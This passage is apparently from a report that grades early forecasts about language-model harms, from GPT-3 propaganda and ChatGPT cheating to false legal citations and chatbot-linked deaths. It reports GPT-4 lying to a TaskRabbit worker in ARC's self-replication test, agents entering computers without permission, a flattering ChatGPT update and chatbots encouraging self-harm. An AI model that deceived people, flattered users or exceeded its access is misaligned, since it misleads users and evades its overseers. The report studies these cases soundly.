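OpenAI had also expected the wrong form of propaganda. Earlier campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make a misleading story look popular.

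Propagandists may still have been interested in GPT-3. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and it published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases.

### Campaigns from 2023 to 2026

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the propaganda site DC Weekly before and after it adopted a language model. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied stories word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian outlet RT. Then it began using a model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant its operators wanted. Researchers can date the change to September 20 because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes with the articles, including one that named GPT-3 as the tool.

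Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's earlier, busier months. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, and a comparison with the slow weeks would have exaggerated the gain. The range of topics also widened, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time, so the model may not account for all of these results.

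DC Weekly also helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news was probably there to make the site look genuine, so it may have helped the yacht story spread even though people weren't sharing the rewritten news itself.

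OpenAI's threat reports cover more ground but are less independent. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five operations that OpenAI had stopped in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. The operations used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate, correct code, and invent names and biographies for fake accounts. Some also generated replies to their own posts to look popular. All five mixed AI-generated material with human writing or memes copied from elsewhere.

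OpenAI measured reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and comes from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. None of the five scored above 2. A score of 2 means that an operation was active on several platforms but did not spread into real communities.

Later reports are similar, with one partial exception. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases of misuse, including influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covered four more influence operations. In one, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports,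 from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The Chinese campaign therefore still needed substantial resources, even with a capable model available.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns that probably came from China. Their operators criticized American tariffs or posed as ordinary people to complain about data centers' effect on electricity prices. Neither campaign gained much real engagement.

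The exception came in August, when OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, that published an index of national "sovereignty" flattering to Russia. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of category 3, which means there were some signs that it reached real audiences. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and replies, but OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 had been copied from other publications.

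### How the early judgments scored

| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Misuse by less skilled people is not immediate | Partly borne out | OpenAI stopped hundreds of misusers within two years, but gave no dates |
| Brown and colleagues | Better models will eventually attract malicious groups | Borne out on kind; timing cannot be scored | Several state-linked operations used them, but "eventually" sets no date |
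| McGuffie and Newhouse (later) | GPT-3 can write convincing extremist text with little effort | Partly borne out | It matched the style, but they tested no readers |
| McGuffie and Newhouse (later) | Without safeguards, extremists will probably use such models successfully | Cannot be scored | Unguarded models exist, but recruits are hard to trace to machine-written text |
| CSET (later) | GPT-3 will help propagandists without replacing them all | Borne out | OpenAI's 2024 cases all mixed AI with other material |
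| CSET (later) | Automated deception may spread across the internet | Cannot be scored | "Plausible but not inevitable" fits either outcome |
| Bender and colleagues (later) | Large models have serious environmental costs | Borne out on kind; scale cannot be scored | Data centers' power use is a public issue by 2026, but the warning named no amount |
| Bender and colleagues (later) | Uncurated text gives models prejudices | Borne out | CSET saw GPT-3 use stereotypes and racist language |
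| Bender and colleagues (later) | Propagandists and recruiters will exploit fluent text | Partly borne out | Propagandists did; the evidence on recruiters is missing |
| Bender and colleagues (later) | The race for size will crowd out other research | Cannot be scored | Nobody can count research that did not happen |

The claim about prejudice was easy to get right, because OpenAI had already reported in the GPT-3 paper that the model associated 83% of 388 occupations more with men than with women.

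In August 2021, Andrew Lohn of CSET told a security conference that there was "very little hope" of detecting GPT-3's messages from the text itself, because they were nearly indistinguishable from human writing. That is probably right about competent operators, but careless ones have published text that was easy to identify. DC Weekly printed its model's notes, and some of the operators in OpenAI's 2024 report posted the model's refusals on social media. These mistakes got through because nobody had read the text before publishing it. Brown and colleagues had assumed that a propagandist could not skip that step.

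### Cheaper, more plentiful, more persuasive

Public discussion of AI propaganda often merges three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that propaganda has become cheaper to make, that people make more of it, and that it changes minds or votes.

The claim about cost has held up. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity. That excludes hardware and training, and in 2021 Lohn still thought the full cost of a widespread campaign was too high for individual hackers, though trivial for a powerful state. By 2024 the operators OpenAI caught were producing more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have without AI. Their savings can't be measured because their budgets are secret. Wack and colleagues couldn't determine costs even for DC Weekly, whose articles they were able to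 count.

The claim that there would be more propaganda is also borne out for particular outlets, especially DC Weekly. It is only partly borne out for propaganda as a whole, because the available counts cover small parts of it. One count covers American political advertising. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that experts warned before the 2024 presidential election that AI could flood voters with faked video and false evidence of fraud. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, attributes only $50,000 of that cycle's advertising to AI-generated ads. For the 2026 midterms, it had identified 220 such ads, worth more than $137 million, by October. Both years' figures appear in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

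In advertising, the warnings about 2024 were early by at least one election. The recorded total rose about 2,700-fold from 2024 to 2026, but the project said its 2026 figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect, and the same problem would affect the 2024 figure. The totals are in dollars, so one expensive ad can count for more than a thousand cheap posts. The examples that Xinhua describes are invented scenes, such as a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton, which GPT-3 could not have produced because it generated only text.

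Experiments give good support to the claim that propaganda changes minds. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by real foreign propagandists with GPT-3 articles on the same themes, using a sample of 8,221 Americans, according to Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claims. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's, according to The Debrief. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best outputs, GPT-3 could be as persuasive as the propagandists under some conditions.

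In a smaller study, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale and colleagues (2023) tested whether 697 people could tell false tweets from true ones. Participants identified 92% of the false tweets written by humans and 89% of those written by GPT-3, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The difference is statistically significant but small. All these experiments used GPT-3, so they may well understate what current models can do.

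Participants in an experiment have also agreed to read the material, whereas a real propagandist has to find readers. Suppose a Telegram channel has 10,000 followers and a tenth of them read an article. If it changes the minds of 19 in every hundred readers, as GPT-3's articles did in the experiment, it persuades 190 people. The number would be smaller if most followers already agreed, and some readers would forget the article by election day. Changing 190 opinions could make a difference in a very close local race, but hardly in a national one.

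The claim about changing minds is therefore partly borne out, because the text affects people who read it, but most known campaigns failed to get people to read theirs. The claim about votes cannot be judged, because the midterm figures date from before polling day and measure spending. A large effect on votes is implausible for the specific campaigns in OpenAI's reports, since hardly anyone saw most of them.

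Misinformation can also do serious harm without changing votes. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly faced threats of violence because of misinformation, and he attributed part of the problem to AI. A false story can endanger an official if a few people believe it strongly.

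### Whether distribution is the bottleneck

Skeptics explain the small audiences by arguing that propagandists always had enough text but too few readers. In a hypothetical operation with two writers and eight people who create accounts, keep them from being banned and gather followers, a model that does all the writing frees two people. If those two join the other eight, the operation has 25% more people working to find an audience, however many extra articles it can now produce.

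The threat reports largely fit this account. OpenAI said in 2024 that AI-generated material must reach an audience like any other, and none of the five operations reached one. The Russian think tank's best audience was on Telegram channels that had built their own followings. Lohn, who was alarmed by GPT-3's writing, also named the number of fake accounts as a practical obstacle, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that he wanted defenders to focus on it.

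These reports cover only the campaigns that were caught. Careless operators are easier to catch and may also be worse at finding readers. In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, machine-written accounts argued with real people for months before the moderators learned of them. OpenAI can also observe only its own users. It reported in 2026 that China's strategy for such operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models, which operators run on their own computers, where no American company can monitor them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its products did little harm.

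This reply is a strong objection to any claim that AI propaganda as a whole has failed, but weaker evidence that hidden successes exist. A campaign that reaches millions leaves posts that journalists, platforms and rival governments can see, even if the model that wrote them ran on a private computer. Wack and colleagues' study did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring. Many small campaigns could stay hidden more easily, as could a successful one whose posts nobody recognizes as coordinated.

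Models increasingly help propagandists with more than writing, contrary to another of the skeptics' assumptions. The operators of the data center campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and used it to edit reports on making accounts credible and avoiding detection. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research, told Xinhua that propagandists can keep altering a post until some version gets past the moderators. Both uses are aimed at distribution, although the data center campaign still found almost no audience.

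Propaganda could also reach voters through chatbots' answers. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, one in five voters said they planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information in an AI search summary. Consultants now advise candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them. A propagandist who could do the same would not need followers. The errors that chatbots make without such influence are a separate problem.

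Defenders may meanwhile be missing more foreign campaigns. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported in October that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the midterms. With fewer people sharing what they find, a low count of foreign campaigns in 2026 would be weaker evidence that few took place than the same count would have been in 2024.

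## ChatGPT (2022): cheating, false answers and harm to users

In 2019 OpenAI's researchers predicted that somebody would eventually offer text generation through a simple public interface, which people without technical skill could misuse. OpenAI itself released such an interface, ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022. It adapted the model from its GPT-3.5 series to hold conversations and offered it as a free "research preview" to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022).

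Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that day that ChatGPT was an early demo with many limitations and "very much a research release", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Staff were told not to present it as a product launch, and some worried that it was unfinished, according to an anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. It had a million users within a week.

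OpenAI warned at release that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. It gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. The model learned to produce the kind of answers people ranked highest, but this process had no reliable check on whether an answer was true. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. People also drew on their own knowledge when they wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, so it could learn to give confident answers without having the information to support them.

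OpenAI did not mention cheating, although its GPT-3 paper had listed fraudulent student essays as a possible misuse. It also did not mention that people might grow attached to a program that talks like a person.

### The end of the essay

Teachers reacted first. On December 6, Stephen Marche (2022), a novelist and former Shakespeare professor, wrote in *The College Essay Is Dead* that the "entire tradition" of the undergraduate essay "is about to be disrupted from the ground up". He quoted a tweet from the previous week by Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto: "You can no longer give take-home exams/homework". Three days later, Herman (2022), a high school teacher in Berkeley, wrote in *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English* that ChatGPT "may signal the end of writing assignments altogether".

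Some students were using AI to write papers before ChatGPT was released. Marche mentions a student in New Zealand who admitted to this in May 2022. The student didn't consider it cheating because the university's rules only forbade getting "somebody else" to do the work. Around the same time, Mike Sharples, a British professor, had GPT-3 write a graduate-level essay, and Marche says he would have given its opening a B+.

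New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT in December at the request of schools, according to Government Technology. Its spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, confirmed the block in January, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about safety and accuracy. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* quoted her as saying the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills". The block covered only the department's devices and networks, so students could get around it with a phone.

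Some teachers thought the alarm was excessive. Adam Stevens, who taught history in Brooklyn, called the block counterproductive and recalled that people had once raised the same alarm about Google. He thought ChatGPT threatened schools mainly because they had trained students to chase points on a grading scheme. An English teacher writing in Inside Higher Ed was skeptical of the "hyperbole" and tried ChatGPT on a college application question to see what it could do.

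The city gave way in May 2023. David Banks, the schools chancellor, said "knee-jerk fear and risk" had motivated the ban, according to Gizmodo.

Surveys don't show the surge in cheating that many teachers feared, at least in the first year. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford had been surveying American high school students about cheating since long before ChatGPT. Typically, 60 to 70% admitted to having cheated in some way in the previous month, and in 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower. But that figure wouldn't change if students who used to copy from friends now copied from ChatGPT, or if they cheated on five assignments instead of one. The Pew Research Center also found that the share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, though much of that use may have been legitimate.

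The evidence on learning is more worrying. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A second version, set up to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and mostly avoided the drop in exam scores. The New York officials' concern was therefore correct for chatbots that simply give answers, but too broad as a judgment of chatbots in general.

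| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan | Teachers can no longer give take-home work | Partly borne out | They still can, but it no longer proves what a student can do alone |
| Herman | Writing assignments may end altogether | Cannot be scored | "May" fits either outcome, and he gave no date |
| Marche | Academia will take ten years to face the change | Not borne out on timing | Professors noticed within days |
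| New York City | ChatGPT harms learning | Partly borne out | The Turkish experiment found harm from one design and little from another |
| Stevens | Blocking it is counterproductive | Cannot be scored | The city relented, but nobody compared blocked and unblocked schools |

Marche predicted that students would take two years to work out the technology, professors three more to notice, and administrators another five to decide "what, if anything, to do about it". Bryan noticed in the first week, much sooner than Marche expected of professors, and New York acted within about a month. Marche could reply that New York hadn't decided much, since the district banned the tool in December and welcomed it in May, and that his last five years run until 2032.

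RealClearBooks' *Why We Must Fight the Demise of the Essay* (August 2025) still called for resistance to the death of the essay. It also notes that the SAT, the American college entrance test, made its essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### False answers from an apparently informed source

OpenAI's warning about false answers has proved correct. Courts provide unusually good evidence of this because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, typically citations of nonexistent cases.

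By late December 2025 Charlotin had found 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them written that year and only about 70 earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, his list had 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American (Vaquill, 2026). It had grown by about five cases a day since late December, though some additions may be older decisions that he found late.

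These figures can't show whether models have become less reliable. Lawyers now use AI more, and judges know to look for fake cases. Charlotin also leaves out filings whose errors no court noticed, and the list covers tools besides ChatGPT. Calculating an error rate would require a count of all the filings that lawyers prepared with AI, including the correct ones.

Tools built for lawyers have the same weakness. Some retrieve real legal documents before answering, which should reduce invention, but they still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, observed that court orders and compulsory training have not ended the problem.

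In December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, told The Daily Beast that because ChatGPT was easy to confuse with a knowledgeable person, people would "take its output as having the force of a real, informed person". He was mainly discussing racist and sexist answers, which he had obtained by asking for them in the form of computer code. But his warning has been borne out, and it describes the lawyers well, since many of them did not check ChatGPT's answers despite strong professional reasons to do so.

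Voters have a harder time spotting false answers, since a wrong registration deadline looks as plausible as the right one. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on questions about voting. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error. In tests covering three states in January and February 2026, none did, but many answers were incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time.

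Later tests were less encouraging. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) reported on six companies' models across ten states. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and ISD thought 12% (roughly 108 of 900) could meaningfully mislead a voter. About half of those were inaccurate and half outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

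The 12% figure combines six companies' models, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse after States United found no errors. The two tests also differed in method. States United used a short list of questions in three states and counted an answer as wrong only if it could disprove a specific fact, while ISD also counted outdated answers. Error rates also depend on topic. In a Forum AI study that included questions about politics as well as procedure, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

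OpenAI was therefore right about the kind of problem, and also about its timing, since it described a defect the model already had. The claim can't be scored for scale because "sometimes" is too vague. It can't be scored for severity either, because OpenAI did not predict how much damage the errors would do and none of these tests checked whether any voters missed a deadline.

### Falsehoods on request

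Commentators worried more about deliberate falsehoods than honest mistakes. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT to write about 100 false stories from its files, often in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist. ChatGPT complied for 80 of them. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, warned that the chatbot could spread misinformation "at unprecedented scale".

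The testers said that they were testing what a malicious person could do, and that ordinary users would not necessarily see such text. The 80% figure is the share of stories the chatbot eventually produced, and some stories took up to five attempts. If a chatbot complies with 30% of requests, a tester who always tries five times will get 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of the stories, while a tester who tries once will get 30%. Anyone able to write a paragraph could have produced the same falsehoods more slowly, so without a comparison group the experiment could not measure uplift.

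The safeguards did not improve quickly. NewsGuard found that ChatGPT running on GPT-4 produced 98 of 100 such stories in August 2023. It had also found 614 websites publishing unreliable AI-generated news with little human oversight. So the claim about ability was right, but the claim about scale faces the problem described under GPT-3, that publishing a lot of propaganda is much easier than getting people to read it.

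Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, went further in February 2023. In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, published by Communications of the ACM, he wrote that people "can and will" use such models to produce "misinformation at massive scale", and called the situation "a disaster in the making". People have used them that way. Nobody has measured how many people the misinformation influenced, so it is unclear whether the result was a disaster.

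### Marcus's forecast of a death

In Wired's list of forecasts for 2023, published in December 2022, Marcus also said he expected the first death tied to a chatbot that coming year, one of the most specific predictions of the period. He wrote it in August, before ChatGPT existed, so it was about language models in general.

In late March 2023 the Belgian press reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, on an app named Chai. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that OpenAI had not made, though some headlines blamed ChatGPT or GPT-3. Marcus wrote in April that the man's widow was convinced he would still be alive without Eliza, and that she and a mental health professional both considered it partly responsible. Marcus thought any competent therapist reading the man's last messages would have urged immediate care. He also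 acknowledged that the man was already vulnerable, that such deaths usually have several causes and that nobody could know for sure what part the chatbot had played.

Whether the forecast came true depends on how strong the tie has to be.

| What the tie requires | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person had used a chatbot shortly before | Borne out | The conversations are documented |
| People close to the case publicly hold it partly responsible | Borne out | The widow and the professional did |
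| The chatbot contributed to the death | Cannot be scored | Nobody knows what he would have done without it |
| A court or official inquiry finds that it caused the death | Not borne out | No such finding is known from 2023 |

On its weakest reading, the forecast deserves no credit, because coincidence alone would fulfil it. If 100 million people use chatbots and die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average, about 190 of them will die by suicide each week. That is 10,000 deaths a year even if chatbots have no effect, and some of those people will have used a chatbot in their last days.

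Marcus had said that causality would be murky, which rules out the strictest reading of his forecast. The second reading requires only a public link, even if the cause remains in doubt, and on that reading he was right about both the kind of event and its timing. It doesn't matter that the model was GPT-J, because the forecast was about chatbots in general. The third reading requires that the chatbot really contributed, which leaves the forecast unscored. Even on the more generous second reading, this is one success, and Marcus gave no probability to show how confident he was.

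In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, published early in 2026, Marcus called the prediction "on-target". He summarized it as "the first chatbot-related death in 2023, perhaps by suicide", and added that his warnings about misinformation and online scams were also coming true. He did not mention another sentence from February 2023, in which he suggested that ChatGPT might come to look like "the greatest publicity stunt in AI history", a glimpse of a future still years away. By June 2026, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, according to a Pew survey cited by States United. Because Marcus hedged, the sentence is hard to mark as wrong, but it underestimated ChatGPT.

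In April 2023, too late to count as a release-time judgment, he also predicted more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". More have followed, though the publicly reported deaths number far fewer than hundreds. The true number could be higher, because a family may never see a relative's conversations.

### Dependence, delusion and the lawsuits

Courts are now considering whether chatbots contributed to particular deaths. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot that had professed love for him. His mother brought the first US federal case to allege that a chatbot had caused a user's death, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protects the chatbot's words as free speech.

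In August 2025 another family sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son, alleging that the company had removed safeguards that would have stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with him as it did. OpenAI said it had added protections for users who show signs of distress. By Marcus's count, the company faced at least eight wrongful-death suits by early 2026. In one, the records allegedly show an adult user trying to resist the chatbot's encouragement.

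These allegations do not establish that the company caused a death. They are still better evidence than the Belgian case, because lawyers in a lawsuit can obtain complete conversations and question the people who designed the product. A court can also ask whether the company should have acted differently, which is easier to answer than what the user would have done without the chatbot.

One reader of Marcus's 2023 post asked how a chatbot differs from a novel. Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, published in 1774, allegedly set off a wave of suicides, yet people don't conclude that novels are a new kind of danger. Marcus had pointed to the scale of chatbot use and the intimacy that people develop with chatbots. A chatbot also replies, so it can reinforce a particular person's belief for weeks, which a book can't do. But it can also detect that someone is in danger and direct them to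 help, so its maker can test and improve how it responds in a crisis.

OpenAI found in April 2025 that training could easily make this behavior worse. It updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree with them. OpenAI had described a milder case of the same problem in its 2022 launch post, where it said ChatGPT was long-winded partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

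A chatbot's agreement is especially risky for someone who is losing touch with reality. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT based simulations on 18 publicly reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot had worsened symptoms such as psychosis or depression. One model played the troubled user and another responded, according to MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*. The researchers used simulations because they had no access to the companies' data. Simulations can show how a model responds to a delusion, but not how often real users have delusions or how a real person would take the reply.

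In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both numbers count users who seemed to be in distress. They don't measure how many became worse because of ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to compare users over time with similar people who do not use chatbots.

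Emotional dependence is harder still to measure. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both.

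Using an AI companion also does not necessarily mean depending on it. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as good or bad. Gault reported that nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. This difference suggests that the product alone does not determine how attached people become.

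### Who saw it coming

The danger was much older than ChatGPT. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the original ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people believed it understood them. In a book published in 1976 he argued that computers should not do certain jobs even if they could do them well. A commenter on Marcus's post raised that argument about the Belgian case, in which the chatbot was also called Eliza.

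Newer evidence also appeared in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it, and the researchers described harm to their mental health. But Replika was sold as a friend, while OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a tool for answering questions and fixing code. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by its stated purpose could easily overlook the study's relevance.

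Of those who commented on language models in those three months, Piantadosi described the misplaced trust and Marcus predicted a death, but neither described dependence on the scale that the later surveys suggest. Even after the Belgian case, Marcus expected misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs to matter more than bad medical and psychiatric advice.

OpenAI asked for the right information in its launch post, saying it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Many of the people in the later cases had been using ChatGPT this way, asking for advice or company. But the company invited users to report problems through a feedback form, and that is a poor way to learn about users who like the harmful answers.

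## GPT-4 (2023): the call for a pause and the doubts about its abilities

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. In the announcement, excerpted by Willison (2023), OpenAI called the model less capable than people in many real-world situations but at human level on various professional and academic tests. It also published a long system card, whereas it had introduced ChatGPT with a short account of the program's faults.

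Eight days after GPT-4's release, an open letter called on developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Some researchers replied that the letter exaggerated what such models could do.

### Twelve areas of risk

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers false answers, harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behavior, interactions with other systems, economic effects, acceleration of AI development, and overreliance. "Emergent behavior" here means abilities nobody intended, such as acting on long-term plans. Later sections of this report return to weapons and cybersecurity and discuss models that were much better at both.

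OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then tested it with more than 50 outside experts. Most of them had academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that this choice of experts probably made the testing focus more on risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

In the card's closing section, OpenAI called the challenges it had listed "imminent". The word suited false answers, which GPT-4 already gave, but was an odd choice for the risk that a model might copy itself onto other computers, which OpenAI described elsewhere in the card as speculative.

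Many entries describe only what may happen, so events can't show whether they were right. One example is the possibility that banks that all consult GPT-4 may make the same decisions and so create a shared risk.

OpenAI was more definite about overreliance. It expected people to trust a model more as its answers improved, and therefore to check them less. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and users catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. A better model makes 5 errors, but its more trusting users catch 1, so 4 get through. GPT-4 had improved, scoring 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of avoiding invented facts. Lawyers have since filed fake citations in court, which fits the forecast but doesn't show that people check less than before.

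OpenAI also warned that dependence on the model might keep people from developing new skills. The experiment in Turkish schools, which used GPT-4, confirmed this for a chatbot that simply gave answers.

The GPT-4 System Card mentions in a footnote that models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them, and that this can get worse as models grow. Two years later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. None of the twelve risk areas in the card concerns emotional attachment, although OpenAI listed encouragement of self-harm among the outputs of an early version of GPT-4.

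### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

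ARC split the problem into smaller tasks, such as phishing a particular person, installing an open-weight language model on a new server and hiding its traces. In one test GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

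GPT-4 could therefore deceive someone when a task called for it, but ARC found it ineffective at replicating and gathering resources by itself. OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

The test was too limited to establish this on its own. ARC could not train the model further for the task, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI said that a reliable judgment of the model it was releasing would require ARC to test the final version and train it for the task. Bowman argued in April 2023 that a model's success on a well-designed test is much more informative than its failure, because a different instruction may bring out a skill that the first one did not.

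The conclusion has held up for GPT-4. Millions of people used the model, many of them connected it to other software, and no one has reported it spreading by itself. That is better evidence than ARC's brief test. "Not yet" left the question open for later models. In 2026 some agents got into computers they had no permission to use, though that is only part of what ARC was testing for.

### Whether waiting would have slowed the race

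OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers and so lower safety standards. It recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in competitions, to estimate how different ways of releasing the model would affect this acceleration. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce it.

OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and it did not wait six more. The forecast that a further delay would slow the race can't be scored, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if OpenAI had waited. OpenAI also published no probabilities and no estimate of how large the slowdown would have been. The forecast would have been right whether the slowdown was two weeks or a year, so no one can tell from it whether the delay would have been worthwhile.

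OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental. It had also learned from earlier releases that launching quietly has limited effect once people can easily try the new abilities.

### What the letter claimed, asked and demanded

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22. More than 1,100 people had signed it by March 29, according to Fortune (2023), and 27,565 by May 5. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

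The signatories made few factual claims. They wrote that AI companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

The letter's most alarming passages ask whether people should automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, risk losing control of civilization, or let machines fill information channels with propaganda. None of these questions includes a date or a probability. A reader may take them as predictions, but a signatory could fairly answer that they ask whether to take a risk without estimating how large it is.

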